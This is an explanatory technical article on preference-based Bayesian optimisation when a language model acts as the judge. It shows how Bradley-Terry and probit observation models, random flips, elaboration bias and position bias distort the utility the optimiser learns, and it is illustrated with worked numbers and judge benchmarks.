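# Language models as preference oracles: how a wrong observation model distorts preference-based optimisation

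## What does preference-based optimisation assume about its answers?

Preference-based optimisation is a family of methods for finding the best setting of something by asking which of two settings is better. It is used when nobody can write down a score, as when engineers adjust the look of a design, the comfort of a room or the gait of a robot. The methods assume that every setting has a hidden score, called its utility. They learn this score from the answers and use the answers so far to choose each new question. Most of the literature calls this preferential Bayesian optimisation, after Bayesian optimisation, an older technique for searching when each trial takes a lot of time or money. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the trials already made, then uses the model's predictions and uncertainty to pick the next one.

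The oracle is whoever or whatever answers the questions. For most of the field's history the oracle was a person, and the reason to ask for comparisons is that people compare options more reliably than they score them. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) starts from this premise. Researchers now also use language models as oracles, and a language model in this role is called a judge. The formulas that turn answers into utilities have mostly stayed the same. They assume a particular pattern of mistakes, and the people who wrote them had human mistakes in mind.

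### One session

Suppose a user adjusts her holiday pictures with a photo filter that has two sliders, brightness and contrast. The program shows her the same picture with setting A and with setting B, and she clicks on the one she prefers, A. The program stores "A beat B", raises its estimate of the utility around A, lowers it around B, and slightly reduces its uncertainty about both. Then it picks another pair. After perhaps thirty clicks, it recommends a setting. A session runs from the first comparison to the recommendation. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes something close to this, with a user who steers an image generator by choosing between two pictures.

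Methods differ mainly in how they pick the next pair. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017), which gave the field its name, explores pairs for which the *probability* of a win is still uncertain. It does not choose the pair with the least predictable answer, because the two settings may be nearly equal, and the answer would then stay close to random however often the user was asked. *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares each new setting with the previous one, which the user has just experienced and may still remember. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) compares each new setting with the best one found so far. Another rule, the expected utility of the best option (EUBO), selects the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility. For the final recommendation,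 González and colleagues choose the setting with the highest average probability of beating a rival drawn from the whole range.

### From utilities to answers and back

The step that matters most here is the update, because it needs an observation model: an assumed probability of each answer, given the utilities of the two options. Two formulas cover nearly all of the work. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, is

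$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)} + e^{u(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A) - u(B))}}$$

where $A \succ B$ means that the oracle prefers A. The log-odds of preferring A equal the utility of A minus the utility of B. If A leads by 1, the oracle picks A 73% of the time.

The probit model comes, in this setting, from Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*. They start from an oracle that never errs and always picks the option with the higher utility. Then they add to each utility a random disturbance from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between two such disturbances has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and so

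$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{u(A) - u(B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The noise scale $\sigma$ sets how large a lead must be before the answer becomes predictable. With a lead of 1, the oracle picks A 92% of the time if $\sigma$ is 0.5, 76% if it is 1, and 64% if it is 2.

Answers cannot fully determine the utility. Adding a constant to every utility changes no probability, as Xu and colleagues note, so only differences are learnable. Multiplying all utilities and $\sigma$ by the same factor also leaves the probabilities unchanged. BoTorch, an open-source library for Bayesian optimisation, therefore fixes $\sigma$ at 1 in its probit likelihood. A noisier oracle is then represented by a smaller spread of utilities.

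The program must also predict the utility of settings that nobody has seen yet, so it uses a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions, under which a function's values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. A kernel, the formula for the correlation between the values at two points, gives nearby slider positions similar utilities. Before any answers arrive, the process is a vague prior over the utility, with mean zero everywhere. Each answer multiplies that prior by one factor from the observation model.

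The filter example is small enough to work by hand. Suppose the prior utility at every setting has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, A and B have correlation 0.5, and $\sigma$ is 1. The model gives A a 50% chance of being picked, and the user picks it. The prior times the factor $\Phi((u(A)-u(B))/\sqrt{2})$ is no longer a normal distribution, so Chu and Ghahramani replace it with the normal distribution that fits best around its peak (the Laplace approximation). They prove that finding the peak is a convex problem. The peak is at $u(A) = 0.22$ and $u(B) = -0.22$. The standard deviation of $u(A)-u(B)$ falls from 1.00 to 0.88, and the predicted chance that the user would pick A again rises to 60%. The estimated utility of a setting C that the user has never seen, with correlation 0.8 to A and 0.4 to B, rises to 0.17 because C resembles A more than B.

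Now suppose she sees the same pair again and picks B. Both estimates go back to zero, but the standard deviation of the difference shrinks further, to 0.78. In this model a contradiction is evidence that two settings are about equally good, which is a sensible interpretation if the person is hesitant but a poor one if an oracle contradicted itself for some other reason.

### The assumptions

Written out, the standard set-up commits its user to the following.

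- There is one utility, and it holds still for the whole session. Preferences cannot run in a circle, and the oracle's taste does not drift between the fifth answer and the twenty-fifth.
- The chance of an error depends only on the difference in utility. Two pairs with the same difference get the same probability, whether the options look alike or have nothing in common.
- Display order has no effect. González and colleagues make this an explicit property of their model: swap the two options and the probability becomes one minus its old value. In Chu and Ghahramani's version it is built into the data, which consist of winners and losers with no record of which option stood on the left.
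- Answers are independent once the utilities are given. The likelihood of a session is the product of the likelihoods of its answers, so ten answers count as ten pieces of evidence even if all ten spring from a single misunderstanding.
- The noise scale is the same for every pair and every moment.

*DT-PBO* (2025), which replaces the Gaussian process with a decision tree, explicitly lists uniform Gaussian noise and independence among the standard model's assumptions. In other papers, readers mostly have to infer these two assumptions from the formulas.

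People don't quite satisfy these assumptions, as researchers in the field know. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* disputes the premise that a single utility can rank everything, and proposes a model that allows circular preferences. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) allows for limits of discernibility, where two options are too close for the oracle to tell apart, and for several conflicting utilities. Researchers still use the assumptions because they are convenient, and because a person's errors, if they are random, tend to cancel out as answers accumulate.

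The basic formulas handle human misclicks badly, so a common addition is a flip rate $\varepsilon$, a constant probability that the recorded answer is the reverse of the intended one, whatever the pair. If $p$ is the probability from the basic model, the new probability is $(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$. The table gives the chance that the oracle picks A.

| Lead of A over B | Bradley-Terry | Probit, $\sigma = 1$ | The same probit with a 10% flip rate |
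|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 92% | 84% |
| 4 | 98% | 99.8% | 90% |

In the bottom row, an answer against a lead of 4 has a probability of about 0.2% without a flip rate, so the fit will change the utilities a lot to explain it. With the flip rate, the same answer has a probability of 10%, and the fit can treat it as an accident. But the model still assumes that a flip is as likely to go against the left-hand option as the right-hand one, and against the long text as the short one. A flip rate therefore accounts for carelessness but not for bias. BoTorch's two pairwise likelihoods, probit and logistic, have no flip-rate parameter.

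### What is in use now

Recent papers have changed the search rules and the computation far more than the observation model. Xu and colleagues formally assume the Bradley-Terry model and derive their guarantees from it, and Kayal and colleagues use the same logistic link. The probit model is at least as common. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses it with an explicit noise scale, and *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) assumes that every comparison follows Chu and Ghahramani's likelihood. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes the pairwise Gaussian process, the combination worked through above, as the standard modelling choice in many methods and uses it with a probit likelihood. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) also builds on the pairwise Gaussian process.

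So a researcher who replaces the person with a language model today will use an observation model from 2005 or 1952 unless she makes an effort to change it. How much harm this does depends on what the language model is used for.

### Stand-in, translator, labeller

A language model can play three roles in preference-based optimisation. As a stand-in, it simulates the person in a benchmark so that researchers can test an optimiser hundreds of times. As a translator, it turns what a real person has said into comparisons. As a labeller, it answers the comparisons itself, cheaply, and researchers hope that its answers match those of the people concerned. The human target is the utility of those people. Papers do not always distinguish these roles, and one prominent system gives two of them to the same model.

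Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues (2026) developed that system, LILO (Language-in-the-Loop Optimization), at Cambridge and Meta. In each round the optimiser runs a batch of trials, a language model writes questions about the results, and the decision maker answers in ordinary prose. The language model then uses everything she has said so far to decide which result in each of several pairs she would prefer. A pairwise Gaussian process with the probit likelihood learns from these labels and proposes the next batch. The method is attractive because one sentence ("safety matters more to me than weight, up to a point") settles many comparisons at once. In the tests, a single message per round could do better than 8 to 16 comparisons, most clearly in the early rounds. Over longer runs the conventional methods caught up with LILO and sometimes overtook it.

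In those tests, Llama-3.3-70b-instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, played the decision maker in place of a person. In the main experiments, the same model was also the translator. The decision maker's prompt described the true utility function, listed the results with their exact utilities, and instructed the model not to give the formula away. Using one model in both roles might make communication easier than it would be between a person and a model. However, performance on three synthetic problems was about the same when Llama-4-scout or Qwen3-14B was the translator and the decision maker was unchanged, which is some evidence against this. It remains a concern that few people know their own preferences as precisely as the simulated decision maker did, and Kobalczyk and colleagues list studies with human decision makers as future work.

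When a language model stands in for users in a benchmark, its errors can distort the ranking of the optimisers. A method may win because it suits an oracle whose answers are lucid and unaffected by fatigue, and then lose its lead with real users. The benchmark has a known utility, so nobody receives a bad recommendation.

An error by the translator damages one person's result. LILO's translator labelled 85% of pairs correctly in the first round and more than 90% later, measured on three synthetic problems. Kobalczyk and colleagues rely on the pairwise likelihood to absorb the noise. Whether it can depends on how the errors are distributed, which accuracy does not measure. The probit model describes wrong labels well if they are scattered among near-ties. But if they come from one misreading, such as taking a passing remark about weight for a priority, they are all biased in the same direction.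 In the main experiments, the model generated 64 labels per round, all from the same conversation and the same summary of it, while the decision maker gave two new answers. The likelihood nonetheless treats the labels as 64 independent pieces of evidence. Since the decision maker is still available, such errors can be corrected by asking again.

Some translators have a stronger safeguard. In *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2026), an engineer describes in words which physics a fast, approximate simulation leaves out. A language model then judges which of two designs needs the larger correction, or abstains. A few runs of an accurate simulation set the weight and sign of the resulting function, so even advice that is consistently wrong in direction can be reversed and used. In a controlled comparison of four levels of knowledge and four language models,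 the level of knowledge accounted for about 93% of the variation in performance between conditions, and the choice of model for about 2%. The 2% figure may not hold for preference problems, because Han and colleagues can measure what they care about, while preference-based optimisation exists for cases where nobody can.

*Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) can also fall back on real measurements. It has the language model name a promising region in each round, arguing that the model is better at coarse guidance than at precise pairwise judgements. LILO's experiments found pairwise labels more useful than numerical scores from the same model. The two claims are compatible, since neither paper compares naming regions with labelling pairs.

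Errors are hardest to detect when the language model serves as the labeller. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes language-model judges as standard for open-ended evaluation. In that role, there is often nothing to check the labels against, such as the known utility in a benchmark, a person's own statement or an accurate simulation. If the labeller favours longer texts or the option in the first position, the optimiser cannot distinguish that preference from quality and will search for settings that satisfy it.

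## What utility is learned from a judge with its own tastes?

As an optimiser collects more answers from a biased labeller, its estimates converge to a definite utility, though not necessarily the human target. Statistical theory describes in general what estimates converge to when the model is wrong. For a judge with one fixed taste, the learned utility can be written as a one-line formula.

### Where a wrong model converges

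Analysts usually fit an observation model by maximum likelihood, choosing the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable. If the model is right, the estimates approach the true utilities as the data grow. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, found that when the model is wrong, the estimates still converge to a well-defined limit, but this limit may differ from the quantity the analyst wanted.

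That limit is the parameter closest to the data in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts data from another. Take a comparison with two possible answers, and suppose that the oracle picks A with probability $p$ while the model predicts $q$. The divergence is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

It is the average log-probability the model loses per answer by predicting $q$ when the truth is $p$. It is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise.

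Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give a short derivation. With many independent answers, the average log-likelihood approaches its expected value, which is a constant that depends only on the oracle, minus the divergence. So the utilities that maximise the likelihood are the ones that minimise the divergence. The argument needs a unique minimum and some technical conditions, for which the notes refer to White. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later book, describes this as giving up on convergence to the truth and asking only for convergence to the best approximation.

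When the data cover many pairs, the fit minimises the average divergence, weighting each pair by how often the oracle sees it. The utility at this minimum is the pseudo-true utility. If no utility can match the oracle on every pair, the pseudo-true utility depends on the questions as well as on the oracle. The Gaussian process prior pulls the estimates towards zero, but its influence fades as answers accumulate, so it cannot correct for a biased oracle in a long session.

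### A judge that adds a preference of its own

Let $\theta_i$ be the human utility of option $i$, and let $x_i$ be a presentation covariate, a feature such as length or formatting that can sway a judge independently of quality. In the simplest case, $x_i$ is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and the judge adds $c$ to the utility of every elaborate answer. Proposition 1 of *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* gives the utility that an ordinary fit, with no term for $x$, learns from this judge.

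The judge prefers A to B whenever

$$\theta_A - \theta_B + c\,(x_A - x_B) + \text{noise} > 0$$

Write $s_i = \theta_i + c\,x_i$. The chance that the judge picks A is then $F(s_A - s_B)$, where $F$ is the normal curve in the probit model and the logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry model. Either curve rises strictly, so each win probability corresponds to exactly one gap. The ordinary fit gives every option a free utility $\tilde{u}_i$ and predicts $F(\tilde{u}_A - \tilde{u}_B)$. If $\tilde{u}_i = s_i$, it reproduces all of the judge's probabilities, and the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value. Apart from adding the same constant to every utility, there is no other solution. Hence

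$$\tilde{u}_i = \theta_i + c\,x_i$$

The learned utility ranks an elaborate answer above a better, terse one whenever the difference in human utility between them is smaller than $c$. Collecting more comparisons does not correct this, because they make the estimate of $\theta + cx$ more precise without adding information about $\theta$ alone.

The proposition assumes that the judge applies the same $c$ to every pair, that the noise is symmetric, and that display order is random, which sets position bias aside. It also assumes that the covariate varies across options and is uncorrelated with human utility. The derivation above never uses the lack of correlation, but assuming it excludes a benign case in which people like elaborate answers too and adding $cx$ mostly stretches the scale. If every gap in human utility is larger than $c$, the learned utility still ranks the options correctly and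 only the distances between them are wrong.

The Bradley-Terry model describes the judge in this example perfectly, so the observation model is not misspecified, but the utility it recovers is the judge's own. White also proposed tests that detect a wrong model from the data. They would not reveal this problem, because the judge's answers fit the model. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) uses a practical check of this sort, measuring how well fitted scores predict comparisons left out of the fit. The paper warns that a judge with a stable bias for length or style may still produce an internally consistent set of comparisons.

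The result also applies to a search over continuous settings. If one slider controls the length of a text, then $\theta + cx$ can be just as smooth a function of the sliders as $\theta$, and a Gaussian process will learn it just as easily.

### Random and directional errors in numbers

Suppose A is better than B by 0.5 log-odds, so a person picks A 62% of the time. If a clerk recording the answers reverses 20% of them at random, A wins 57% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit to the recorded answers then gives a gap of 0.30 log-odds. This is smaller than the true gap, but it still favours A, and with enough answers the fit will reliably rank A above B.

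If a judge that adds 1.78 for elaboration replaces the person, and only B is elaborate, the gap becomes $0.5 - 1.78 = -1.28$ and the judge picks A 22% of the time. The table also shows what happens if the analyst fits a model with an assumed flip rate of 20%.

| Oracle | Picks A | Gap from an ordinary fit | Gap from a fit that assumes 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 62% | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Person, with 20% of answers flipped | 57% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
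| Judge that adds 1.78 to B | 22% | −1.28 | −3.50 |

Including the flip rate corrects the second row exactly but makes the third row worse. If 20% of answers are assumed to be accidents, those accidents explain nearly all of the 22% support for A, so the estimated margin in favour of B becomes even larger.

More answers from this judge also increase confidence in the wrong sign. The divergence between the judge's 22% and the person's 62% is 0.34, so each answer favours the judge's gap over the human one by 0.34 in log-likelihood on average. After 100 answers on this pair, the data favour the wrong gap by a factor of more than $10^{14}$.

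A bias of 1.78 reverses any human preference for the terse option that is smaller than 1.78, which includes pairs where a person would pick the terse option up to 86% of the time. The figure is an estimate for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on that judge's own log-odds scale. Combining it with a human gap of 0.5 is an illustration, not a measurement of a real pair.

### Many options and uneven comparisons

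Random flips at a rate below one half can change the estimated order of many options, though not of two, because they shrink large utility gaps proportionally more than small ones. At a 20% flip rate, no option can win more than 80% of the time, so an ordinary fit to a single pair never gives a gap above 1.39. A true gap of 1.9 is estimated as 0.95, half its size, and a true gap of 4 as 1.32, a third of its size.

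Suppose option P beats a baseline by 4, option Q beats the same baseline by 1.9, and option R beats Q by 1.9. R is then 3.8 above the baseline, so P is the best option. If the oracle compares only these three pairs, the ordinary fit places P at 1.32. It shrinks each gap of 1.9 to about 0.95, which places R at 1.91. The fit therefore recommends R, and collecting more answers does not correct this. The oracle's errors are random, but the fit shrinks the single large gap by more than the two moderate gaps combined.

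A constant flip rate would not change the order of the options if the oracle compared all pairs equally often. A Bradley-Terry fit would then rank options by their total wins, and the flips would change every option's expected total by the same linear formula. If the model is right, the fit also converges to the true utilities when some pairs are compared more often than others. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) prove this for general comparison designs in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*. The precision for a given pair depends on how well other comparisons connect the two options.

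The distortion requires both an uneven design and unmodelled flips. Preference-based optimisation makes the design uneven because its search rules concentrate on settings that look promising. In the example with P and R, a model with the correct flip rate would recover the gaps of 4 and 3.8.

### What a constant flip rate can correct

Much of the recent work on this correction concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training a language model on pairs of answers with one marked as preferred. DPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model and defines an answer's utility by how much more probable the trained model makes it than the original model did. The mathematics of noisy labels is the same for this utility as for any other.

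Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume a known flip rate $\varepsilon$. Let $L$ be the ordinary loss for the recorded answer and $L'$ the loss for the opposite answer. They replace $L$ with

$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L - \varepsilon\,L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over the random flips, the terms for the wrong answer cancel, leaving the ordinary loss on the intended answer. However, the correction increases their bound on the estimation error by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so the method needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data to keep the same bound. That is 2.8 times as much at a 20% flip rate and 25 times at 40%.

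The method works when labels are flipped at random. In one experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model to write positive film reviews and reversed 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO reached a mean reward of 0.88. The corrected version reached 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels.

A simulation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) shows what the correction fixes and what it doesn't. It models utility as a weighted sum of features. The relative error measures the distance between the learned and true weights. The angle, in radians, measures only the error in the weights' proportions, which determine how the options rank. The figures are averages over flip rates from 10% to 40%.

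| | Random flips: relative error | Random flips: angle | Feature-dependent flips: relative error | Feature-dependent flips: angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.167 | 0.153 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.632 | 0.383 | 0.666 | 0.591 |
| DPO corrected for a constant flip rate | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.556 | 0.592 |

The correction restores much of the scale but does not improve the angle. Feature-dependent flips are the ones that resemble a biased judge's errors, because Luo and colleagues tied them to a feature unrelated to the true preference. Under these flips, the angle is considerably worse than under random flips, with or without the correction.

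Luo and colleagues propose giving each answer its own reliability weight, so that the fit can discount or reverse implausible answers. This works well for errors on easy pairs. When the simulated errors fell only on pairs with a true gap of at least 3.5, the method flagged 95% of them, and 91% of its flags were correct. But for feature-dependent flips it reduced the angle only to 0.566. The method flags answers that contradict the fitted utility, and answers that follow a consistent taste have already shaped that utility. The theoretical guarantee also requires the first fit to point in the right direction, and Luo and colleagues note that a feature-dependent minority of flips can prevent this.

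Reversed answers are also hard to detect when the two options have similar utilities. With one answer per pair and a 50% prior probability that it was reversed, someone who knew the true utilities would still be wrong 38% of the time about whether it was reversed at a utility gap of 0.5.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the probability of a flip depend on the pair instead of keeping it constant, which is closer to how a biased judge behaves. But according to Luo and colleagues, the approach is consistent only if its model of the flips is correct, and it is a separate question whether comparisons alone can reveal how a judge's bias works.

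### Fifteen judges on one task

The size of $c$ varies a lot between language models. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* estimates it on a benchmark where the true quality of every item is known. Each item is an overview of the Moon made of six statements from a bank of 12 true and 12 false ones, and its quality is the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Half of the items are terse, and the other half add an authoritative-sounding but empty clause to each statement. Whether an item has these added clauses is nearly uncorrelated with its quality, so the lack of correlation in Proposition 1 holds approximately by design.

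A pool contains 30 overviews, five of which are fully correct. The judge sees every pair in both orders, 870 comparisons in all, and is asked which overview is more accurate and complete. The last column gives the share of the five correct overviews that an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit ranks in its top five.

| Judge | Pools | Estimated $c$ for elaboration | Top five recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | +1.78 | 50% |
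| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | +1.45 | 64% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3 | +1.32 | 60% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | +1.00 | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 3 | +0.63 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +0.46 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 2 | +0.44 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | +0.38 | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 10 | +0.34 | 86% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 1 | +0.22 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | 100% |
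| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | 12% |

For the five judges at the top of the table, the ordinary fit converged to the wrong set, and more comparisons did not improve it. The strongest judges have almost no preference for elaboration and recover the top five perfectly. But bias is only loosely related to capability. Phi-4 is a small model with little bias, and two judges prefer terse answers. The weakest judge fails mainly because its judgements contain little information about quality.

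The coefficients are more reliable for comparing judges than as absolute values. A judge's choices alone cannot separate $c$ from quality, so the prior used in the fit partly determines each estimate. The judges are still comparable because they share the same prior and the same kind of items. For Llama-3.1-8B on the Moon task, the paper reports +1.78 in its main table but +0.99 elsewhere. With 0.99 in the two-option example, the judge would pick A 38% of the time, so the learned utility difference would still have the wrong sign.

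In separate, more direct tests of a judge's tastes, GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate answer in every pair with equal content. It also preferred answers with extra formatting every time, but penalised obvious filler. It therefore favours answers that appear substantial, and word count would be a poor measure of that preference.

How much a judge's own tastes distort the learned utility depends on the options it compares. LLMBar contains answer pairs with human labels, and in some parts of it the worse answer looks attractive. In one such part, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer in 40% of pairs, although human labellers preferred it in only 13%. In the part with ordinary pairs, the figures were 55% and 56%. A judge can therefore look unbiased on ordinary pairs and still fail on pairs where the longer answer is worse.

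### Do better models solve the problem?

The table is good evidence that a capable model need not have this bias. Someone who wants factual overviews ranked and can afford a strong judge may not need to worry much about elaboration. But the evidence for the best judges is thin, because Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini-2.5-pro each judged only one pool, and the paper describes such results as no bias detected in a small sample. Strong judges also cost 10 to 100 times more per comparison than cheap ones, which matters when an optimiser or benchmark needs thousands of comparisons.

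A judge that has lost one taste may still have others. Several of the strong judges in the table, including Claude Opus 4.8, still had a considerable preference for the first position. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested for twelve kinds of bias by changing something that should not affect the verdict, such as adding an invented book citation to an answer or rewriting it in a more emotional tone. Significant biases persisted on some tasks even in the advanced models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those models are now old, so the study is more useful as a list of things to test than as a description of current judges.

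The Moon benchmark also has a correct answer for every pair with different quality. A more capable model knows more about the Moon, so its verdicts unsurprisingly depend less on how an answer sounds. Preference-based optimisation often deals with questions that have no correct answer, like which of two versions of a holiday picture looks better. A model can see the difference between the pictures very well and still like brighter ones than the user does. Proposition 1 applies to this taste as it does to elaboration, with brightness as the covariate, so the recommended setting will be too bright for the user.

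## How does position bias vary with the quality gap?

Position bias depends on the order in which options are shown, unlike a taste for elaborate answers, which favours the same option in either order. If a judge favours whatever comes first, the bias helps A in one order and B in the other, so a program can detect it by asking about the pair in both orders. It is harder to find out whether the bias is the same for every pair. A judge might ignore the order when one option is plainly better and rely on it when the two are close. The standard observation models include no order effect, and a researcher who wants to add one has to know what form it takes.

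### Fifteen judges, both orders

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma et al., 2025) tested 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families on 22 tasks. Eight tasks come from MTBench, which has open-ended questions on subjects such as writing, maths and coding, and the other 14 come from DevBench, which covers software design. On MTBench, the judges compared answers from 30 language models with those of one fixed opponent, Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, they compared answers from 10 models with a human answer. Every judge saw every pair in both orders, giving 7,040 verdicts per judge and 105,600 in total. The abstract reports over 150,000, probably because an appendix adds another seven open models.

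The study uses three measures.

- Repetition stability is the share of the most common answer when the judge gets the same question in the same order three times. A coin toss would score 0.75 on average.
- Position consistency is the share of pairs for which the judge names the same winner in both orders.
- Preference fairness gives the direction of the bias. It runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the first place to +1 for one that always picks the second.

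The published formula for preference fairness looks more complicated than it is. Let $f$ be the share of all pairs on which the judge is inconsistent and leans to the first place, and $s$ the share on which it leans to the second. Shi and colleagues compute

$$s\cdot\frac{s}{f+s} - f\cdot\frac{f}{f+s}$$

and rescale the result to the range from −1 to 1. The expression simplifies to $s - f$. If a judge is consistent on 70 of 100 pairs, picks the second place twice on 24 and the first place twice on 6, its consistency is 0.70 and its fairness score is 0.18. When ties are impossible, $f - s$ is also exactly the average order effect, because an option wins in a share $f$ of pairs only when it comes first and in a share $s$ only when it comes second.

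The table gives a selection of judges, with Llama-4-Scout from the appendix.

| Judge | Stability, MTBench | Consistency, MTBench | Fairness, MTBench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | +0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | +0.01 | 0.76 | +0.22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
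| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.62 | +0.23 | 0.84 | +0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | +0.18 | 0.23 | +0.75 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.95 | 0.79 | +0.05 | 0.12 | +0.88 |

The models in the table are old by now, but the results still show that a judge's position bias on one kind of task is a poor guide to its bias on another. Llama-4-Scout does respectably on MTBench, but on DevBench it picks whichever answer comes second, almost regardless of content. The inconsistency is also mostly not random. GPT-4o almost never changed its answer when Shi and colleagues repeated a question, yet it changed its verdict on 24% of pairs when they swapped the order of the answers.

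On both benchmarks, every judge's consistency forms a rough parabola when plotted against the competing model's win rate. Consistency is lowest where the model wins about half the time and rises as the win rate approaches either extreme. Preference fairness varies less regularly. It moves towards zero at the extremes for the Claude and Gemini Pro judges, while the GPT judges stay close to zero throughout.

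A regression on all judges suggests the same. Leaving out the quality gap raised the unexplained variation in consistency by 25% on MTBench and 24% on DevBench. It raised the unexplained variation in preference fairness by 1.5% and 3%, whereas leaving out the judge's identity raised it by 46% and 135%. The regression may understate the gap's role in fairness, because fairness can be positive or negative, and biases that shrink to zero from opposite sides partly cancel. Answer length hardly mattered for either measure.

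The rise in consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because an oracle with no position bias would also become more consistent as the gap grows. An oracle that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly and answers independently each time names the same winner twice in 50% of pairs at a utility gap of 0, 61% at a gap of 1, 79% at 2 and 96% at 4. The capable judges' high repetition stability is evidence against this explanation in their case. But the way Shi and colleagues measure the gap raises another difficulty.

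### The gap comes from the judge's own verdicts

Shi and colleagues measure quality from the judge's own decisions. For each competing model, they count the pairs it won in both orders, add half of the ties and half of the inconsistent pairs, and divide by the number of pairs. The quality gap is the distance between this overall win rate and one half.

Let $w$ be the share of pairs that the model wins in both orders and $l$ the share that it loses in both. The remaining pairs count half, so

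$$\text{gap} = \left| w + \frac{1-w-l}{2} - \frac{1}{2} \right| = \frac{|w-l|}{2}$$

Since $w + l$ cannot exceed the position consistency, consistency is always at least twice the gap. At a gap of 0.4, at least 80% of pairs must be consistent, and at the largest possible gap of 0.5, all of them must be. The lower corners of the plot would therefore be empty whatever the judge's pattern of bias. Similarly, preference fairness cannot be further from zero than one minus twice the gap.

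Position bias also changes the measured quality gap that it is supposed to depend on. Suppose two judges compare the same 100 pairs of answers. The first is consistent on 60 pairs, choosing the competing model in 50 and the opponent in 10, which gives a gap of 0.20. The second has the same preferences but a stronger position bias, so it is consistent on only 30 pairs. It splits these 25 to 5, which gives a gap of 0.10. The stronger bias therefore makes the same comparisons look harder.

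Some of the parabola is a result of arithmetic, and the published figures are not enough to work out how much. The claim that the bias shrinks as the quality gap grows is still plausible. Testing it requires measuring the gap from another source, such as human ratings or items of known quality. It also requires defining "the bias shrinks", because the meaning depends on how the order effect is modelled.

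### Three models of the order effect

The gap now means the difference in the judge's utility between the better and the worse option, measured in log-odds, and $p$ is the probability that the judge picks the better option when order has no effect.

The **flip model** assumes a constant flip rate, as preference-based optimisation already does. Flips are equally likely in either display order, so the order effect is zero at every quality gap.

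In the **pick-first model**, the judge ignores the content and picks the first option with a constant probability $\lambda$. Otherwise, it picks the better option with probability $p$. The better option therefore wins with probability $\lambda + (1-\lambda)p$ when it comes first and $(1-\lambda)p$ when it comes second, a difference of $\lambda$ at every quality gap.

The **constant-κ model** treats the first place as a small bonus in utility. It adds a constant κ (kappa) to the log-odds of whichever option comes first:

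$$\log\frac{P(\text{better wins})}{P(\text{worse wins})} = \text{gap} + \kappa \;\text{ (better option first)}, \qquad \text{gap} - \kappa \;\text{ (better option second)}$$

A negative κ means that the judge favours the second position. Davidson and Beaver introduced this model in 1977 by extending the Bradley-Terry model to account for order effects. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges and gives each judge its own κ.

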